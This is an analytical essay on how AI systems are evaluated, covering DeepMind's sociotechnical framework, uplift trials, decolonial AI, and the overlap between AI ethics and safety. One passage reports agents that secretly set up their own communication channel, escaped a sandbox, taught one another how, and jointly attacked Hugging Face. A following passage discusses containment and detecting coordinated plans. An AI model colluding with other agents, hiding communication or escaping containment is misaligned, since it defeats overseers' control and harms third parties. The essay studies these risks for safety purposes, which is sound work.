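Some systemic effects appear only after many people have adopted a system. By then the harm may have happened, and institutions may depend on the technology. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and connect it to David Collingridge's dilemma about the social control of technology. Early in a technology's development, people can still change its direction but know little about its effects, and by the time they know more, they can change less.

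They propose evaluating a system both before its release and throughout its use. Before release, researchers can make forecasts or study comparable technologies. A hospital can then try the system on a small scale, and after a wider release the developer can monitor what happens and update the software. Medicine already combines early tests with later monitoring. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues point out that an American database of adverse events helped researchers discover that COVID-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

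Forecasts are the weakest part of this answer. Well-informed forecasters overestimated the AI group's success rate in the laboratory trial about fivefold. To predict effects on society, they must also estimate what would follow from a change in novices' skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. No laboratory result can confirm that doubling, because it also depends on who wants to cause an outbreak and what would stop them.

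Even after release, it can be hard to tell which changes AI has caused. Suppose companies hire fewer young people after chatbots become common. The chatbots may have taken over junior work, but higher interest rates or earlier overhiring could produce the same figures. Forecasts based on job descriptions don't resolve this, because they estimate how many of a job's tasks AI could do, and a worker in a job with many such tasks may become more productive or may lose the job.

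Experiments make it easier to identify a cause, but the results may not hold on a larger scale. If one firm gives its staff an AI tool, it may win customers from its rivals, but that advantage can disappear once every firm has the tool. Researchers sometimes find a natural experiment, in which an outside event gives some places access before others. One study compared places with different levels of access to ChatGPT by their activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Natural experiments are rare, and their conclusions depend on strong assumptions about what else differed between the places.

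A company can't always keep a promise to correct problems later. Righetti notes that if a later trial finds a danger, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. But it can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Evidence gathered after release is therefore much less useful for downloadable models, which strengthens the case for delaying their release based on capability evaluations alone.

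### Time and money

Developers also have practical reasons to prefer benchmarks. Weidinger and colleagues say that automated tests are cheap enough to repeat throughout development, while a long study of people in one workplace is more accurate but slow and expensive. They recommend mixing methods. They also think developers should test training data and small versions of a model early, because hazards tend to become much more expensive to fix later.

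The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. That is less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, but far more than the $0.4 million for the VCT. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but Righetti argues that this advantage is smaller than it looks, because models now outscore experts on most new benchmarks within months. He thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise laboratory trials.

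Time is the harder problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. By the time Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis in November 2026, newer models no longer made some of the mistakes that had held the participants back. A study of this kind can therefore accurately describe models that most people have stopped using.

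Righetti proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, each with several models, and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run in between. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues similarly suggest that early and late evidence should inform each other. For example, if monitoring showed that programmers often misunderstood AI-written code that worked correctly, developers could start testing whether the code was easy to read. This seems the most convincing reply to the complaint about cost, because a slow study doesn't have to cover every model if it shows which quick tests predict what happens to people. But such studies will need repeating, since a benchmark that predicted novices' results with 2025 models may not predict them with later ones.

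### Limits of a wider evaluation

The argument also creates a problem for its own remedy. If safety depends on context, no set of studies will cover every context in which people can use a general-purpose model. Weidinger and colleagues write that combining the three layers provides a comprehensive evaluation, but later concede that some harms will always escape evaluation. Evaluators can't test for failures that nobody has imagined, and small effects spread across millions of users may be impossible to separate from the effects of other causes.

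Weidinger and colleagues suggest that evaluators imagine particular uses, start with the riskiest, and follow the steps a user would take. Evaluators must then decide whose risks come first and how much harm is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues say that such decisions always involve values, and that legitimate institutions or fair public deliberation should set the thresholds.

A wider evaluation can itself do harm. To find out whether a system works equally well for different groups, researchers may have to collect sensitive information about people's ethnicity or sexuality, and some communities may reasonably prefer not to be studied.

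Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test. Weidinger and colleagues expect Goodhart's law, which Isaac had applied to police statistics, to affect AI evaluations too. They want evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers. A set of questions is easier to keep secret than a trial with 153 participants, but the trial is harder to game because a developer would have to change how well real people do the work.

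## The case for joining AI ethics and AI safety

Asked about the dangers of AI in a 2020 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Isaac said that "the threats overlap". He was comparing the harms of systems already in use, such as predictive policing, with those that people fear from more advanced ones. If these harms have enough in common, AI ethics and AI safety address parts of the same problem.

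Until then Isaac had mostly studied existing systems. He was also a guest on Google DeepMind's *AI for everyone*, an episode about the ethics of building and using AI. He and his colleagues make a fuller case for the overlap between AI ethics and AI safety in their papers.

### Colonial history as a guide to future harm

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, use the history of colonialism to help predict whom a new technology will harm. They call the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule coloniality. For example, a country can govern itself for decades while foreign governments and companies still set the terms on which it trades and buys technology. In a response for a Boston Review forum, the three traced algorithmic oppression, the unjust treatment of social groups through automated systems, to "the colonial project".

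"Decolonial AI" borrows two terms from historians: the metropole, a centre of power, and the periphery, which has less power and disputes the metropole's authority. The paper suggests that technology companies now resemble metropoles, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. Someone planning a new system can use this comparison to ask where a company would test it if the law at home prevented testing there. Moving risky or unethical research to places with weaker protections is known as ethics dumping.

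Mohamed and colleagues use the example of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used personal data to target voters. They say the company tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain. It intended to use them later in American and British elections. They ask why the company's conduct attracted international attention only after it began to affect Western democracies.

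The dates fit Nigeria better than Kenya. Cambridge Analytica had already worked on the American presidential election of 2016, so the Kenyan election of 2017 can't have been a test for it. The wider point, that people with weak legal protection may bear a technology's risks first, doesn't depend on the order of the elections. But the scandal was well known by 2020, so the example shows only that the theory can explain a harm afterwards. To show that the theory provides foresight, someone would have to make a prediction and check it, which Mohamed and colleagues don't do.

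Scholars of colonialism, including Anne McClintock, have criticised the division into centres and peripheries for reducing people's lives to crude opposites such as "the West and the rest". Mohamed and colleagues accept that this is a danger. Kenya's government, for example, may have little power over a foreign technology company but a great deal over the Kenyans it enrols in a biometric identity system. Mohamed and colleagues recommend combining the theory with other approaches, such as economic analysis and historical criticism. That should make the theory more accurate, but it also makes it harder to draw definite predictions from it.

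The paper is more convincing about who decides what counts as harm. At the G20 summit in 2019, South Africa, India and Indonesia were among the countries that refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on how data should move across borders, because they felt it did not represent their interests. Mohamed and colleagues also discuss the Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines that focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They call both issues critical but object that the guidelines were written without considering whose values they represented, or the people in conflict zones in developing countries, who feel such risks first.

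One remedy Mohamed and colleagues propose is "reverse tutelage", in which people with power learn from people without it. Their example is software that scores online comments for toxicity. Affected users exposed its limitations, and the developers documented improvements in later releases. Mohamed and colleagues also want researchers to discuss social safety alongside technical safety. Weidinger and colleagues later cited their paper and *AI safety on whose terms?*, by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, among those that had identified a sociotechnical gap in AI safety.

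### Two descriptions of the same fault

The best evidence that the threats overlap comes from an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems had typically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs and turned more of them away. Mohamed and colleagues use the case to make a point about values, connecting the outcome to the health systems' emphasis on value for money over reducing inequality.

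An AI safety researcher would call this a specification problem, a mismatch between what people want a system to do and what it does. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm found the most expensive ones. An advanced AI system that pursued a poor substitute for its developers' aims would have the same fault, and the consequences could be much larger. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety therefore both have reason to study how organisations choose such substitutes and why they fail to notice when one goes wrong.

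However, the health algorithm could not stop anybody from correcting it. Once researchers found the disparity, a developer could choose a better measure of need. Researchers who study loss of control also worry about systems that might evade correction, and biased algorithms like this one offer little guidance on that.

### Following bias as AI changes

Weidinger and colleagues argue that generative AI is bringing the concerns of AI ethics and AI safety together, because the harms that the two communities study now have more similar timescales and arise from comparable technology. They propose a shared framework in which each risk follows a "pathway" as time passes and capability grows. A risk area such as bias persists but takes new and more complex forms.

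An early form of this bias appears in classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Mohamed and colleagues cite research in which hate speech detectors classed language used by Black and queer people as toxic. A website that relies on such a detector may delete their posts. Language models can also write stereotypes. Their developers may add a filter for toxic language, but such filters can remove a disproportionate amount of content from some groups. The bias of older classifiers can therefore persist in the safety measures of newer systems.

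An image generator may mostly draw women when asked for a nurse, and a model that interprets photographs may make unfounded guesses about the people in them. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which evaluators show a model a picture of a person and ask how educated that person is. A photograph seldom shows this, so a confident answer may come from a stereotype.

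AI agents would take the same risk further. Suppose an agent reads job applications, looks up the candidates online and sends out rejections by itself. A stereotype that would once have appeared in a sentence can now keep someone from getting an interview before anybody at the company has looked at the list of candidates. The employer would need to know whom the agent rejects, a question for AI ethics researchers, and whether anyone could notice and stop it, a question for AI safety researchers.

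Bias is a favourable example for the framework, because a category that broad will persist almost by definition. The pathway is useful only if what researchers learn about one form of a risk helps them with the next. DeepMind's experience suggests it helps to some extent. Its researchers say they developed increasingly sophisticated tests of discriminatory bias over three models, Gopher, Sparrow and Gemini. For Gemini they could reuse BBQ, an existing multiple-choice test, but they also had to devise new tests for models that combine text with images or video. They couldn't always translate English test prompts, because many harms take different forms in different cultures.

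### Shared methods at Google DeepMind

The 2024 paper on Gemini, whose senior authors are Isaac and fellow DeepMind researcher Allan Dafoe, covers both established harms, such as bias and breaches of privacy, and emerging risks, such as AI-assisted bioweapons. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues report that different communities tend to study the two kinds of risk, but that the methods, infrastructure and institutions for evaluating them are largely the same.

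One reason to join AI ethics and AI safety is that they can use the same testing methods. Test questions hidden from a model's developers are useful whether the test concerns hate speech or biological weapons, and DeepMind's teams used such questions to test Gemini. The teams also employed red teamers, who changed tactics according to the model's replies and could find failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. This work can expose testers to disturbing material whatever the risk under study, so DeepMind limited their hours and let them opt out.

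This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison to a developer that kept the two kinds of evaluation separate. It supports the modest claim that the communities can share tools. It is harder to show that they should also share priorities, and people in both communities have reasons to doubt it.

### Attention to present harms

Some critics think that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Sarah Myers West, who manages the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, says in *OpenAI’s chief scientist helped to create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety* that a focus on controlling future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon". She wants action on near-term harms, such as biased systems and leaks of private information.

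A shared framework doesn't fully resolve the tension between AI ethics and AI safety, because the two communities may still compete for the same money and political attention. A government that spends its time on bioweapons has less time to address discrimination in hiring. The framework can include both subjects without determining how much money and attention each should get.

Some evidence suggests that future risks had not displaced present ones in evaluation. Representation harms were among the most common subjects in the survey by Weidinger and colleagues. The rules DeepMind set for Gemini Ultra concentrated on areas such as child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and harassment. But a count of tests can't measure what legislators or company directors paid attention to, and West's objection mainly concerns where people choose to intervene.

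The distinction between present and future has also become less clear. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes the attack, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. After failing at a task, 1,200 agents built their own message board, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Some broke out of their sandbox, a closed test environment with no internet access, and told the others how. About 700 then joined the attack. Loss of control can therefore no longer be dismissed as a concern only about systems that don't exist.

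### Technical work on loss of control

The same incident supports an objection from the other side, that loss of control needs technical work of its own. To prevent another such attack, researchers would have to understand why the agents looked for a way round their restrictions, build a sandbox that could contain them and learn to detect a coordinated plan before the agents acted on it. Interviews with users would help little with these tasks. Some of them may require examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers, using methods that Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues consider promising.

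They can accept this objection and still argue for cooperation, since they claim only that most of their concepts apply across many of the communities. DeepMind itself kept some specialisation. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed work on ethical and safety grounds, while a separate AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks.

An escape by AI agents is also caused partly by people's decisions about how many agents to run, what access to give them and who will watch for trouble. An investigator following Leveson's approach would examine those decisions together with the flaw in the sandbox. This would help explain how an attack got so far, but somebody would still have to repair the sandbox and find out why the agents behaved as they did. The evidence supports regular cooperation between the AI ethics and AI safety communities better than it supports merging them.

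### Who should evaluate what

Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibility for each kind of evaluation to whoever has the best knowledge and access. Developers know most about the model, so they should make sure its capabilities are tested. Companies that build applications are best placed to study their users. Governments, civic groups and other outside parties are often best placed to study effects on society, because they may have specialist knowledge of fields such as finance or public health. Governments are also responsible for long-term public safety.

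Suppose one company trains a model and another turns it into a tool that summarises patients' records. The first company would test how often the model makes mistakes, and the second would study whether doctors notice them. A health regulator could then look for changes in care across many hospitals. These responsibilities overlap, and outside auditors may have good reason to repeat the first company's tests.

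This division is less clear when one company does several of these jobs. Google trains Gemini, builds products with it and can collect data on how people use them. Google therefore controls much of the evidence about Gemini's safety while also having a commercial interest in releasing the model.

Weidinger and colleagues want the people who evaluate a system for safety to be separate from those who develop it. Separation makes it easier to keep tests secret, and evaluators from outside the company would add credibility. Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluators to have enough staff and computing power, and their results to reach decision-makers before a release. If there is a serious risk, the organisation must be able to delay the release or suspend a system already in use.

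DeepMind put part of this into practice with Gemini. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues distinguish development evaluations, which engineers use to improve a model as they build it, from assurance evaluations, which inform the decision to release it. The assurance tests were at "arm's length", meaning the development team could not see the prompts. Before the first Gemini release, the Responsibility and Safety Council met to learn how to interpret the coming results. Outside organisations also tested the model.

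But the council was a panel of senior DeepMind experts, so the company was still judging its own product. In the paper's example of a review that had an effect, reviews of early models that handled both text and images showed that better measures of bias were needed, and researchers then developed them. This improved later tests, but it is a much smaller step than delaying a release.

### Google's reorganisation in 2026

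Google has moved its evaluators both closer to and further from the people who build its models. In April 2024 it transferred Responsible AI teams from its research division to DeepMind to be, in the words of Google's *Building for our AI future*, "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 news emerged that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* had seen the internal email announcing the change. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September.

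These may not be the same people who joined DeepMind in 2024, and Blueprint for Free Speech does not mention Isaac in its account of the move. The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically, so it was already combining subjects that the two communities had tended to study separately.

Members of the team feared the move would make their research less independent. They also expected less access to the work of Gemini's developers, which would make it harder to know what to investigate. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company denied that its safety programmes would suffer and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

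The move puts more distance between evaluators and developers, which is part of what Weidinger and colleagues had asked for. But a division that lobbies governments has its own interest in the results. If the team found that a model could help somebody make a weapon, for example, it could weaken the company's case against stricter regulation. The team could come to rely less on Gemini's developers but more on the people who defend Google's policies.

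The possible loss of access is at least as serious. Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues point out that even evaluators from outside a company need early access to its models and direct contact with its experts. The effect of the move will depend largely on whether the team still receives models in time to test them and whether its findings can delay a release. Google's statement to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, addresses neither point.
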